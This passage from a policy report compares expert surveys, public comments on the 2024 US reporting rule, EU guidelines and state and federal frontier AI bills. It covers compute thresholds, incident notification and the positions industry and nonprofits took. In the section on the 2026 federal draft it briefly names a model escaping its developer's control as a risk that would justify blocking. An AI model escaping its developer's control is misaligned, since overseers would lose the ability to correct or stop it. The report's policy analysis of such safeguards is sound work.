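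Early results showed only small differences between the forecasts of these groups. If later results also show this, disagreement over regulation probably doesn't come mainly from different expectations about how fast AI will advance. People who make the same forecast can still disagree about who should bear the cost of preparing for it.

LEAP's questions are about what will happen, not what the law should require. Its second wave covered AI in science, and *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* describes a fourth wave on AI research, company valuations and hiring. The eighth wave, reported in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026), covered AI's overall impact and when AGI might arrive. No survey since the OECD's appears to have asked experts about thresholds or notification and published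 the answers by sector. LEAP's panel already has the industry and think-tank members needed for such a comparison.

### Who answers these surveys

The results of expert surveys also depend on how many people from each sector reply. For *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (2024), Uuk, Brouwer and colleagues invited 303 experts to judge 27 ways of reducing risks from models above the EU's 10^25 FLOP threshold. Seventy-six (25%) replied, and people in industry made up 17.2% of those invited but only 7.9% of those who replied.

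Those percentages correspond to about six replies from 52 people in industry. The approximate response rates by sector are:

| Sector | Invited | Replied | Response rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Industry | 52 | 6 | 12% |
| Academia | 114 | 31 | 27% |
| Nonprofits | 103 | 30 | 29% |

Uuk and colleagues suggest that academics and people at nonprofits may be more concerned about AI risks than industry practitioners, and that the survey may have missed practical knowledge about implementation. Some company employees may also have been wary of answering because the corresponding author worked at the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk.

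If the six industry respondents were typical of industry, correcting for the shortage of industry replies by raising industry's share from 7.9% to 17.2% would change any overall percentage by at most 9.3 points. The change would be that large only if everyone in industry disagreed with everyone else. A majority would still agree that incident reports and sharing security information would be effective, since between 70% and 91% of respondents agreed, depending on the type of risk. The result is less certain for "intolerable risk thresholds", which a third party would set and which would halt development or deployment. Agreement ranged from 51% to 78%, so the lowest figure could fall below half.

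A more serious problem is that the six industry respondents may not be typical. If the most sceptical industry experts ignored the invitation, reweighting the six replies would not recover their views. Uuk and colleagues also asked participants to assume that the law would require each measure, that companies would implement it well and that a capable regulator would supervise them. This is a reasonable way to isolate a measure's value, but it excludes many of the practical objections that companies raise.

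In the 2023 survey, by contrast, about half the respondents worked at labs. The overall mean for notifying a state actor before deployment was 0.90. If only 7.9% of respondents had worked at labs, and lab and non-lab respondents had each given the same answers, the mean would have been about 1.18. The mix of respondents alone can therefore change measured expert support for notification by more than a quarter of a point.

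### What depends on the meaning of "industry"

Industry and non-industry respondents differ most consistently in their support for telling public authorities about a model before any harm has occurred. Staff at frontier developers averaged 0.55 on notifying a state actor before deployment in 2023, and the OECD's private-sector respondents, who came from business more generally, averaged 0.50 on notifying an independent public body when a model exceeds a capability threshold. Both averages are positive, but people outside industry were clearly more supportive in both surveys.

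The 2023 result also makes the OECD's notification gap harder to dismiss as chance. That gap was not statistically significant after correcting for 98 comparisons, but someone who had read the earlier survey could have predicted its direction. Testing a prediction about notification requires correcting only for the eight OECD statements on whom to notify, which lowers the z-value cutoff to about 2.7. The gap's z-value was 3.1. However, the 2023 gap could itself be chance, the same people may have answered both surveys, and the OECD's five published gaps did not include the one for notifying governments.

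Support for incident reporting is also widespread. Lab staff, academics and civil society all rated it highly in 2023, and it was among the top measures in the survey by Uuk and colleagues, although few of that survey's respondents came from industry. Opposition to a particular reporting law may therefore come from its deadlines, definitions or penalties, which none of these surveys asked about.

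Views on compute seem to depend more on which part of industry is answering. The OECD's private-sector respondents were divided on using compute thresholds to select models for scrutiny. In 2023, lab staff rated registering training runs "above a certain size" with a state actor at 0.87, which is in effect support for a compute threshold that triggers notification. They also supported increasing the compute of their largest training runs only gradually, about as strongly as other respondents did (1.13 compared with 1.23).

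Staff at frontier developers may accept compute thresholds more readily than business people in general, perhaps because their employers expect to be covered wherever the threshold is set, while smaller firms may worry about crossing it later. But the gap may also exist because the questions differed, the surveys were more than a year apart, and most of the lab staff worked on safety or governance. Asking both groups the same question about 10^25 and 10^26 FLOP could separate these explanations.

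## Written comments on government reporting and threshold proposals

Written comments record what organisations ask for when a government proposes a specific rule, with a threshold, deadlines and questions to answer, whereas surveys record how individuals rate general statements. The most useful case is a reporting rule that the US Commerce Department proposed in September 2024, because trade associations, think tanks and AI safety nonprofits all commented on the same text.

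None of the three large trade associations that commented opposed the duty to report or the 10^26 threshold. They wanted fewer reports, fewer questions and stronger confidentiality. The nonprofits wanted faster notice of surprises and more information, and several wanted employees to be able to report on their own. Two EU consultations add some evidence, but neither shows what companies and their critics think of the 10^25 threshold.

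### The 2024 reporting rule

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) published its proposal in the Federal Register (2024), the US government's official journal, on 11 September 2024. The proposal would have made the reporting required by Executive Order 14110 quarterly. BIS had already sent a mandatory survey to the companies it had identified in January 2024, so some had answered one round of questions before they saw the proposed rule.

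Two activities would have triggered a report: a training run of more than 10^26 operations, and acquiring, developing or coming to possess a computing cluster with networking faster than 300 gigabits per second and a theoretical maximum above 10^20 operations per second. The executive order had set the networking figure at 100 gigabits per second, as the law firm Mayer Brown (2024) pointed out, so BIS's version could not cover more clusters than the order's.

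A cluster right at the threshold of 10^20 operations per second could train a model that reaches the 10^26-operation reporting threshold in about 12 days. At half its rated speed, it would need about 23 days.

Each quarter, a company would email BIS a list of the reportable activities it planned for the next six months. BIS would then send questions, and the company would have 30 days to answer. The questions had to cover the executive order's topics, such as security and red-teaming, but could go beyond them. A company with nothing further to report would have to confirm this for seven more quarters. BIS defined "company" broadly enough to include universities and research centres.

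The proposal from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) required companies to report to the government but not to change their conduct. Its legal basis was the Defense Production Act, which lets the president collect information about industries that support national defence. BIS wanted to know which companies could build advanced models, how safe and secure those models were, and whether the government should stimulate their development.

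BIS estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the thresholds, all of them "well-resourced technology companies", and that complying would take them 5,000 hours a year in total.

The rule does not appear to have become final. It rested on an order that President Trump revoked four months later. Jenner & Block's *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule*, a law firm's briefing on a related export rule, calls the order "now-repealed". The comments therefore show what each organisation wanted, but not which requests BIS would have granted.

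### What the commenters asked for

The three trade associations were the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA); the Software & Information Industry Association (SIIA, 2024), which has nearly 400 member companies; and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024), which represents businesses of all kinds.

The Center for Data Innovation's *Comments to the Bureau of Industry and Security's Proposed Rule* is harder to classify as industry or non-industry. The Center is a think tank that belongs to the nonprofit Information Technology and Innovation Foundation. Its comment doesn't list its funders, so readers can't tell from it whether companies covered by the rule fund the Center.

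The last two organisations in the main comparison are nonprofits. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS) summarised its recommendations in *Response to BIS RFC on Establishment of Reporting Requirements*. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI, 2024) studies the risks of AI that surpasses human intelligence.

In the table, FOIA is the Freedom of Information Act, which lets members of the public request government records.

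| Commenter | Frequency of reports | Metric | Confidentiality | Scope | Who else may report |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CCIA | Every six or 12 months, with 60 days to answer questions | Measure compute consistently, using the Frontier Model Forum's principles | FOIA exemption; a safer channel than email | Essential data only; a short confirmation if nothing has changed | No request |
| SIIA | Every six or 12 months | Same as CCIA | Clarify FOIA status; isolated storage | Only data needed for national defence; align with foreign rules | No request |
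| U.S. Chamber of Commerce | Once a year | No request | FOIA exemption; secure storage | Clarify whether companies must report the same cluster repeatedly | No request |
| Center for Data Innovation | No request | Replace compute with performance | No request | Adjust the duties for open-source models | No request |
| IAPS | Quarterly, plus extra reports on sudden breakthroughs | No request | Share safety-critical information with selected bodies | Develop reporting standards with many stakeholders | Company staff and third parties, voluntarily |
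| MIRI | Quarterly, plus prompt notice of unplanned developments | Keep compute for now; update the threshold regularly | Three tiers of secrecy | Add cluster locations and customers, internal forecasts and shutdown plans | No request |

#### How often to report

Industry and non-industry commenters were closer on reporting frequency than their preferred schedules suggest. MIRI considered quarterly reports appropriate and apparently regarded anything less frequent than every six months as insufficient. CCIA and SIIA would have accepted reports every six months, and only the Chamber insisted on annual reports.

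The commenters differed more over how quickly developers should report events that occur between reports. MIRI wanted developers to give notice within about a week if they unexpectedly decided to train a model above the threshold. *Input on Federal AI Reporting Requirements* (Chaudhry, 2024), a submission for the nonprofit Future of Life Institute, also proposed a one-week deadline, but for dangerous capabilities that a company had not foreseen. Palisade Research, another AI safety nonprofit, suggested five days for major capability improvements with imminent implications for national defence.

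If a company decides on a training run just after filing a report, the government may not learn of it until the company's next report, which could be three months away under BIS's schedule or a year away under the Chamber's. A cluster at BIS's threshold could complete a 10^26-operation run in under a month, so with annual reports a developer could plan, train and release a model before telling the government about it. MIRI also warned that a fixed schedule might encourage companies to start risky runs just after reporting.

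#### How much work it would take

All three trade associations argued that BIS had underestimated the work. Each divided 5,000 hours by 15 companies to get about 333 hours per company a year. The Chamber described this as the maximum BIS expected for each company, but it is the lowest average consistent with BIS's figures. With five companies, for example, the average would be 1,000 hours.

None of the associations gave an estimate of its own. CCIA cited "industry experience", SIIA cited its members' experience, and the Chamber had surveyed its members but did not include the results.

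The commenters may still be right that BIS's estimate of 333 hours a year is too low. It allows about 83 hours per quarter, or two weeks' work for one person, to report on a frontier developer's plans, security and testing. The Chamber said the staff needed would include teams for computing infrastructure, modelling, red-teaming, demand forecasting and legal advice. But even ten times BIS's estimate would be about 3,300 hours a year, less than two full-time jobs. That is a small cost for a company that spends millions of dollars on a training run, although some of the hours would come from technical experts who are hard to replace.

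#### What to measure

No trade association objected to using compute. CCIA and SIIA wanted every company to calculate it the same way, and recommended the Frontier Model Forum's principles. The lack of objections is more consistent with the 2023 survey, in which staff at frontier developers mostly supported registering large training runs, than with the OECD survey, in which private-sector respondents were divided on compute thresholds.

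The Center for Data Innovation made the clearest objection to compute thresholds. It argued that a model trained with less compute could be more dangerous than one trained with more, and proposed thresholds based on performance. One of its main references was a paper that the AI developer Cohere had published on its website. The Center did not explain how a performance threshold would apply to models that a company had planned but not yet trained. BIS wanted six months' notice of such models, so the change would have removed much of that early warning.

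MIRI also called compute an imperfect proxy but considered it the best measure available. Its main concern was that a fixed threshold would miss increasingly capable models as training became more efficient. It estimated that the compute needed for a given level of performance halves about every eight months. At that rate, a capability that took 10^26 operations in October 2024 would take about 10^25 by the end of 2026.

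Several commenters asked BIS to keep the threshold up to date, but they did not all want it to move in the same direction. MIRI expected it might have to fall. Mozilla (2024), which makes the Firefox browser, wanted a review at least every six months so that the rule stayed focused on frontier models and did not cover a wider group of developers. This suggests a rising threshold. BIS likewise expected updates to limit the number of companies covered.

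#### Who should see the information

All three trade associations worried that the reports could leak. BIS already planned to treat them as confidential under the Defense Production Act, which bars disclosure unless the president decides that withholding the information would be contrary to national defence. The associations still wanted BIS to settle whether the reports were exempt from FOIA requests. CCIA and SIIA also objected to sending sensitive information by email, and SIIA suggested a secure portal like one the US cybersecurity agency uses for software suppliers.

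MIRI shared the concern about security. It compared some algorithmic insights to weapons designs and wanted the highest protection for them. But it did not want secrecy to limit what companies had to report, and it thought results from tests of dangerous capabilities should go to the government's AI Safety Institute. IAPS went further and suggested that BIS could become a clearing house that passes safety-critical information to other bodies. A company might accept confidential reporting to BIS but oppose the clearing house, because each additional recipient increases the risk of a leak.

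#### Whether employees could report separately

IAPS, Chaudhry and Palisade Research all proposed a channel for employees to contact BIS directly. Chaudhry argued that a company's report might be misleading or leave out an honest disagreement among its researchers. Palisade also wanted BIS to interview employees from several teams every quarter.

The trade associations' comments did not mention such an employee channel, perhaps only because BIS had not proposed one in the draft they were responding to. The difference is still important because an employee channel would let the government check a company's account, while less frequent company reports would make the government more dependent on that account.

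### Objections to the duty and objections to its burden

Most industry requests were about the burden of reporting. The associations wanted longer reporting intervals, clearer definitions, less duplication and safer storage, all of which are compatible with a duty to report. SIIA explicitly supported the executive order's aim of balancing safety with competitiveness. The Center for Data Innovation agreed that collecting data would help the government understand the industry, even though it opposed the compute threshold.

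Some requests could still have weakened the reporting duty. Annual reporting would have delayed notice of some training runs by up to a year. SIIA also wanted BIS to ask less about "pauses" in development and more about whether companies had the right safeguards. That might have produced more accurate answers but could have left BIS without a clear statement of when a company would stop development.

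Mozilla's comment shows why one organisation can want both more and less reporting. Mozilla has a nonprofit foundation that owns a commercial subsidiary, and it also invests in AI startups. It asked how the rule would apply to a volunteer who contributes to an open-source project that later crosses the threshold, and when an idea becomes a "planned" activity. Clarifying these points could reduce the reporting burden, but Mozilla also wanted BIS to consider asking about training data and tests for bias, which would have added to it.

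The lack of objections to the reporting duty is weak evidence that companies supported it. The executive order already required reporting, and BIS told commenters that the order determined much of the information to be reported. An association could hope to change how often companies reported or what they were asked, but had little chance of persuading BIS to drop the rule. Disputes over bills are better evidence of whether companies support a duty, because opponents can try to block a bill entirely.

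One nonprofit addressed the legal basis for the reporting requirements. The Center for AI Policy's *Comment on BIS Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced AI Models* (2024) supported the requirements and urged Congress to authorise them explicitly in a statute, which would have survived the revocation of the order.

### How much weight comments can bear

A written comment is good evidence of the position an organisation was willing to state publicly on a given date, but much weaker evidence of what its leaders privately believed, since they may have had reasons to ask for more or less than they thought was right.

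Trade associations' comments are also hard to interpret because their members can disagree. BIS expected the rule to cover at most 15 companies. Even if all of them belonged to SIIA, they would make up about 4% of its membership. SIIA's position could therefore reflect the views of the few members most affected, a compromise among many, or the judgement of its policy staff. None of the three associations described disagreements among its members.

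The comments may also not be independent of each other. CCIA, SIIA and the Chamber all made the same 333-hour calculation and asked for less frequent reports and for clarity about clusters already in use. CCIA and SIIA cited the same Frontier Model Forum document. The associations may have shared drafts or members, or reached the same conclusions independently. Either way, a regulator should not count three similar submissions as three separate findings. The same applies to the nonprofits that proposed employee reporting.

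These comments show only the views of those who submitted them. The submissions compared here come from associations, think tanks, nonprofits and Mozilla, and none is from a frontier developer or an academic writing in their own name. Others may have filed comments that are not included here, and a developer may have let its trade association speak for it. Most of the nonprofits focus on severe risks from advanced AI, so they cannot represent everyone outside industry.

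Comments can still contain facts a regulator can check. For example, BIS could have asked the companies that answered its January 2024 survey how many hours it took. Their records would have been more useful than BIS's estimate or the associations' unquantified objections.

### The EU's 2025 consultation

Guidelines can change how companies count compute towards the EU's 10^25 threshold, but not the threshold itself, which is set in the AI Act. The European Commission's *Commission seeks input to clarify rules for general-purpose AI models* (2025) announced a month-long consultation from 22 April 2025 on such guidelines.

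The AI Office's draft, *Targeted consultation in preparation of the Commission guidelines* (2025), also proposed a much lower compute threshold for deciding whether a model counts as general-purpose AI at all. Providers of such models have lighter duties, such as documentation and a copyright policy. The AI Office called compute an imperfect proxy but the best available metric for legal certainty, much as MIRI had in the United States.

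The Commission published the final guidelines in July. The table draws on the draft and on Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), a law firm's comparison of the two versions.

| Issue | Draft, April 2025 | Final guidelines, July 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Presumption of systemic risk | Above 10^25 FLOP, set by the Act | Unchanged |
| Threshold for a general-purpose model | 10^22 FLOP, as a presumption | 10^23 FLOP, as an indication alongside what the model can generate |
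| Accuracy of compute estimates | Approximations valid if they change the result by less than 5% | Estimates must be accurate to within 30% |
| Synthetic training data | Compute used to generate it counts | Compute used to generate publicly accessible data does not count |
| Later changes by the original developer | Large changes could create a new model | Always the same model |
| Notification | Estimate compute before the main training run and notify within two weeks if it meets the threshold | Notice may be due before training is complete |

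Most of these changes made compliance easier. The AI Office had based its 10^22 figure on four models, most with about one billion parameters. Three of them had used more than 10^22 FLOP, but only one, an image generator, had used more than 10^23. The tenfold increase would therefore put two of the four below the threshold.

The 30% margin matters more for the 10^25 threshold. If a model actually took 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP to train, an estimate 30% too low would be 8.4 × 10^24, below the threshold, so the developer could make an acceptable estimate and conclude that it had nothing to notify. An estimate 5% too low would still be above the threshold.

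The Commission's final guidelines kept early notification, so notice can still be due before training ends. The draft had told providers to estimate their compute before the main training run. The final guidelines also explained how a provider can argue that a model above 10^25 FLOP does not pose systemic risk. The provider has to make the case, and the Commission will consider how far the model exceeds the threshold. If the Commission rejects the argument, the model counts as having systemic risk from the moment it met the conditions.

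Orrick's comparison does not link the easier terms, or any other change, to a particular respondent. It therefore can't show whether industry, civil society or academics persuaded the Commission, or what each group said about 10^25. The AI Office may also have changed its mind after looking at more models, since the final guidelines include more examples behind the 10^23 figure. Respondents were not limited to AI developers. AFME, a trade body for financial markets, submitted its *Consultation Response* (2025).

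The EU has since addressed one of the complaints US trade associations made about BIS. According to the European Commission, providers submit documents through a dedicated platform designed to keep them confidential, rather than by ordinary email.

### Business and other views in the EU's 2020 consultation

An earlier EU consultation allows a much larger comparison. In 2020, the Commission sought views on a white paper setting out options for what became the AI Act. *AI Regulation in the European Union* (Tallberg, Lundgren and Geith, 2023) analyses 505 of the 1,216 responses, excluding those from private citizens, organisations outside the EU and anonymous respondents.

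The sample contained 201 businesses and business associations, 109 nongovernmental organisations (NGOs), 85 academic institutions and 110 others, including trade unions and public authorities. Respondents had rated six concerns about AI, such as discrimination and threats to safety, from 1 ("not important at all") to 5 ("very important"). They had also rated six possible legal requirements, including record-keeping, human oversight and the quality of training data. Tallberg and colleagues averaged each set of six ratings and used regression to estimate a mean for each group.

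| Group | Concern about AI | Support for mandatory requirements |
|---|---|---|
| Business | 3.92 | 4.18 |
| Academic institutions | 4.39 | 4.54 |
| NGOs | 4.60 | 4.72 |
| Others | 4.57 | 4.76 |

Business was less concerned and less supportive of strict rules than every other group, but it still rated mandatory requirements as important. Its support was 0.36 points lower than that of academic institutions and 0.54 points lower than that of NGOs. The five published gaps in the OECD survey ranged from 0.78 to 0.96 on an equally wide scale, though they were the largest of 98 gaps and the survey involved far fewer people. The 2020 gaps may somewhat understate the differences, because NGOs and others scored close to the maximum of 5.

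The difference did not depend on any single question. It also held when Tallberg and colleagues compared organisations within the same country and when they excluded those based in Belgium, where many lobbying groups have offices.

Organisations that all supported regulation could still want different laws. In the written answers, CCIA's European branch warned that strict liability for AI would have a "chilling effect on innovation", while an NGO that works with undocumented migrants wanted a trusted outsider to check compliance instead of leaving companies to regulate themselves. An organisation holding either position could have given "human oversight" a score of 4 or 5.

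None of the questions that Tallberg and colleagues analysed concerned compute thresholds or notification. The consultation also took place before ChatGPT, when people mostly associated "AI regulation" with systems for tasks such as policing, hiring and medical diagnosis. Its results are therefore evidence of a general difference in outlook between business and other organisations, which may or may not extend to views on a 10^25 FLOP threshold. As is usual with consultations, nobody knows the full population of interested organisations, and earlier research disagrees about whether EU consultations over-represent business.

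Within industry, the study found that technology companies and their associations scored about 0.4 points lower on concern than other businesses, but the difference was not significant at the 5% level. The two groups' support for mandatory requirements was nearly the same, at 4.06 and 4.22 respectively. Only 52 of the 201 business respondents were in technology, so the sample could have been too small to detect a moderate difference.

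The gap between business and other respondents was also wider in countries with stronger commercial AI sectors. Predicted business support for mandatory requirements was about 4.4 in countries with the weakest sectors and 4.1 in those with the strongest. This may be because companies with more to gain from AI prefer lighter rules, but companies in those countries may also know more about what the requirements would involve.

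## Positions taken on frontier AI bills, 2024 to 2026

From 2024 to 2026, lawmakers in California and New York kept the compute threshold at 10^26 operations and bargained over the duties, the penalties and the financial conditions attached to the threshold.

In 2026 the frontier developer Anthropic proposed a lower threshold, 10^25, for a federal law. David Sacks, an investor and former White House AI adviser, objected that it would burden startups. AI safety advocates objected that the draft bill based on the proposal was too weak.

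The scope of three state bills changed as follows:

| Bill | Earlier version | Final version |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 1047 | Above 10^26 operations, or similar performance (February 2024) | Above 10^26 operations and $100 million in training cost (August 2024, vetoed) |
| California SB 53 | Above 10^26 operations (July 2025) | Above 10^26 operations, with heavier duties only above $500 million in revenue (September 2025) |
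| New York RAISE Act | Above 10^26 operations and $100 million in compute cost (June 2025) | Above 10^26 operations, with heavier duties only above $500 million in revenue (March 2026) |

### SB 1047 in California

State senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. The first version covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations and models likely to perform as well as a 2024 model trained with that much compute. By August the legislature had dropped the performance test and added a cost test, so the bill covered a newly trained model only if it exceeded both 10^26 operations and $100 million in training cost.

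The cost test would have loosened the rule over time. If 10^26 operations cost $100 million one year and the price of computing then fell by 30%, the same money would buy about 1.4 × 10^26 operations, and a model would need that much compute before the law applied.

Developers of covered models would have had to write a safety protocol, be able to shut the model down, hire an auditor every year and report safety incidents to the attorney general within 72 hours. They could not have released a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Most of the argument was about these duties and the liability that came with them, rather than the 10^26 threshold.

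#### Companies and investors

OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed California's SB 1047 in 2024. OpenAI wrote to State Senator Scott Wiener, who introduced the bill, that rules on frontier AI should come from the federal government and that a state law could drive engineers and companies out of California. Meta argued that developers would stop releasing open models if the law held them responsible for what other people did with them. Elon Musk, whose company xAI was also training frontier models, supported the bill.

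The investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and the startup accelerator Y Combinator campaigned against California's SB 1047, largely on behalf of startups. Few startups could spend $100 million on a single training run, so most would have had no direct duties under the bill. They could still have been harmed if Meta or another large developer had stopped releasing models they built on.

In July 2024, Anthropic told the legislature that it would support SB 1047 if amended. It wanted the state to penalise developers for harm they caused rather than for inadequate precautions beforehand, and to drop a planned new regulator, the Frontier Model Division. The August amendments removed the regulator and mostly limited penalties to cases where harm had occurred or was imminent. Wiener publicly linked the changes to Anthropic's concerns. Anthropic then told Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill's benefits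 probably outweighed its costs, though it wasn't certain.

There is good evidence that Anthropic influenced the bill, because it requested specific changes in writing, the text then changed to match several of them, and the bill's author acknowledged the connection. But the changes concerned enforcement and left the main compute and cost thresholds as they were.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave his account in a December 2026 post. 凤凰网's *一边训练Claude，一边给AI“踩刹车”？* (2026), a Chinese news article, translates it in full. Amodei wrote that he had expected a veto unless at least one large AI company supported the bill or stayed neutral, and that Anthropic was not yet large enough to count. He drafted several alternative designs for the bill and wrote most of the letter proposing amendments. He also tried to persuade other companies to soften their opposition and thought he had nearly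 succeeded, but they decided the amended bill was still too strict.

The 2024 letters and amendments support Amodei's account of Anthropic's own requests, but the claims about private negotiations with other companies rest on his word. He also wrote that an investor, whom he did not name, had made extreme threats to get Anthropic to oppose the bill outright.

#### Academics and employees

Academics were also divided. The AI researchers Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell supported the bill, as did the law professor Lawrence Lessig. Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Andrew Ng and Yann LeCun opposed it.

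These three opponents also had industry roles. Li had founded a startup, Ng ran an investment fund and LeCun was Meta's chief AI scientist. But Hinton had spent a decade at Google, so a career in industry did not reliably predict opposition. A survey that allowed one sector per person could have recorded Li as an academic and LeCun as either an academic or a company employee.

In a September 2024 letter, more than 100 current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta and xAI urged Newsom to sign the bill, which OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed. The letter shows that people with direct knowledge of a company's models may disagree with its official position. But the signatories were a small, self-selected share of the companies' staff, so the letter can't show what most employees thought.

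#### The veto

Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024. His veto message criticised the bill for covering only the largest and most expensive models, since smaller, specialised models could be just as dangerous. Investors had made almost the opposite complaint, that the bill would burden small companies. If Newsom's stated reason was his real one, he would have objected more to a bill with a higher threshold.

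The companies that opposed the bill got the outcome they wanted, but that doesn't prove they caused it. Newsom had also heard from members of Congress, academics and investors who opposed the bill. Amodei's belief that a large company's neutrality was needed is only an informed guess about the governor's thinking.

### SB 53 and the revenue threshold

Wiener's next bill, SB 53, replaced most of SB 1047's requirements with transparency. It did not prohibit the release of dangerous models.

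After the veto, Newsom asked a group of academics and policy experts, co-led by Li, to advise on frontier AI. In their June 2025 report, they considered compute the most attractive of the cost-based thresholds, but best used with other measures. They were sceptical of general thresholds based on developer size. The July version of SB 53 relied on a compute threshold of 10^26 operations. In September the legislature nevertheless added a developer-size threshold, limiting the heavier duties to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue. It also removed a requirement for independent audits, which would have begun in 2030.

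Both changes reduced the burden on developers. According to Amodei's account in 凤凰网, Anthropic had written an earlier and stronger draft that became one of the inputs to SB 53. He wrote that the bill's authors then had to compromise so that at least one large AI company other than Anthropic would support the bill or stay neutral. He did not name that company or say which provisions it wanted removed. His account makes industry influence plausible, but it doesn't show whether the revenue threshold was part of that compromise or whether legislators added it to protect small firms.

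OpenAI asked Governor Newsom in August 2025 to treat companies as compliant with California's rules if they had signed the EU's code of practice or had a safety agreement with a federal agency. The final law has a narrower provision that lets California's emergency-services office accept incident reporting under a federal rule that is at least as strict. The resemblance is weak evidence that OpenAI influenced the law, since legislators often try, without being asked, to avoid duplicating federal requirements.

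Anthropic endorsed SB 53 shortly before it passed, calling the 10^26 threshold an acceptable starting point but warning that some powerful models might fall below it. Months later, Anthropic proposed a lower threshold.

In October 2025, Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, accused Anthropic of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" (Pietsch, 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*). Regulatory capture means that companies bend regulation to serve their own interests. Sacks also held Anthropic mainly responsible for a wave of state rules that he said was harming startups.

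Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, called the criticism perplexing. According to The Decoder, he said that Anthropic had backed SB 53 because federal progress was slow, and that simple national standards could protect smaller firms. SB 53's revenue threshold supports his defence of backing the bill, because it spares startups the heavier duties.

### New York and Illinois

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025. The bill covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations and more than $100 million in compute costs. It placed its main duties on developers that had spent more than $100 million in total on training such models. It prohibited releasing a model that would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and allowed penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones.

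Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill in December 2025 on condition that the legislature amend it. The amended law uses California's revenue threshold, drops the prohibition on release, and cuts the maximum penalties to $1 million and $3 million. It keeps the 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents.

Replacing training cost with revenue reduced the duties of some companies and increased those of others. A startup that had spent $150 million on training but earned $50 million a year would have had the main duties under the June version, but now has only light ones. The June version would not have covered a profitable technology company that trained a model above 10^26 operations for $60 million, but the amended law covers it in full.

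The amendments suited companies that wanted uniform state rules and smaller penalties. Hochul's office presented the amendments as creating a common standard with California. President Trump had signed an executive order against state AI laws a few days before she signed the bill. Company lobbying, the wish for uniformity and federal pressure could each explain the changes, and it is impossible to tell from the text alone which did.

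Illinois's SB 315 includes the annual independent audit that California had dropped. In 凤凰网, Amodei described SB 315 as the country's strongest law and wrote that Anthropic had played a key role in passing it. That may well be true, since Anthropic was advocating independent evaluation around that time. But his post does not identify a clause that Anthropic proposed or changed, so the influence the company claims is not visible in the law's text.

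OpenAI also changed its approach to state laws. In 2024 it opposed SB 1047, arguing that regulation belonged at the federal level. By June 2026 it was proposing a "reverse federalism" in which a federal law would adopt recent and pending state laws, according to Khan (2026), in *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*.

### The 2026 federal draft

The dispute over 10^25 began in June 2026, when Anthropic published *Policy on the AI Exponential*. The proposal called for tests, public reporting, independent evaluation, security programmes and a government power to block dangerous models. These rules would apply only to models above 10^25 operations whose developers either earned more than $500 million in AI-related revenue or spent more than $1 billion on AI research and development. The accompanying framework (Anthropic, 2026) described covered models as capable enough to pose catastrophic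 risks, with the revenue and spending thresholds meant to capture very large developers.

Anthropic then gave congressional offices a version written as legislation. Politico obtained the confidential draft and reported on it on 16 October. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) quotes a company spokesperson confirming that the bill "represents the proposals outlined in Anthropic's Advanced AI Framework".

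The draft's main provisions, as Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, described them, were:

- **Evaluation:** Independent evaluators would register with the Commerce Department. Developers could pay them, as long as payment did not depend on the result.
- **Notification:** An evaluator that found an imminent risk would have to tell the Commerce Department within 72 hours.
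- **Blocking:** The department could ask a federal court to block a model that posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control.
- **Preemption:** The federal law would override some state laws on public disclosure, third-party evaluation and incident reporting.

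Under the draft, a model could be subject to evaluation at 10^25 operations, a lower threshold than the states', but the government could stop it only if it posed an imminent risk of mass casualties or comparable damage.

#### Sacks's objection to 10^25

Sacks criticized the threshold the day after the leak. In a post quoted in 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026), he asked whether 10^25 was still the frontier. He accepted that some of the ideas could be reasonable for true frontier companies, but argued that the bill as written would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley".

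Sacks repeated the objection on 30 November, after Amodei again called for federal legislation. According to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026), Sacks argued that well-funded laboratories could absorb the cost of compliance more easily than smaller firms and independent developers. The article put leading models at roughly 10^27 operations, about 100 times the proposed threshold.

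The objection is strong against a rule based on 10^25 operations alone. A thousand Nvidia A100s running at the rated speed given at the start would reach that total in about a year, and newer chips would take less time. Many startups could eventually afford that.

It is much weaker against the scope Anthropic published in June, because most startups meet neither financial condition. The table shows how the different rules would apply to hypothetical developers. The state column is based on the three enacted laws, and revenue is AI-related unless stated otherwise.

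| Developer | State laws | Anthropic's June scope | 10^25 alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Startup: 3 × 10^25 operations, $50 million revenue, $200 million AI research spending | Not covered | Not covered | Covered |
| Well-funded laboratory: 3 × 10^25 operations, $50 million revenue, $1.5 billion AI research spending | Not covered | Covered | Covered |
| Established AI company: 3 × 10^25 operations, $2 billion revenue | Not covered | Covered | Covered |
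| Diversified company: 2 × 10^26 operations, $10 billion total revenue, $100 million from AI, $400 million AI research spending | Heavier duties | Not covered | Covered |

Anthropic's June scope is therefore broader than the states' in some cases and narrower in others. Its research-spending condition would cover a laboratory with little revenue, but counting only AI revenue could exempt a diversified company that the states cover.

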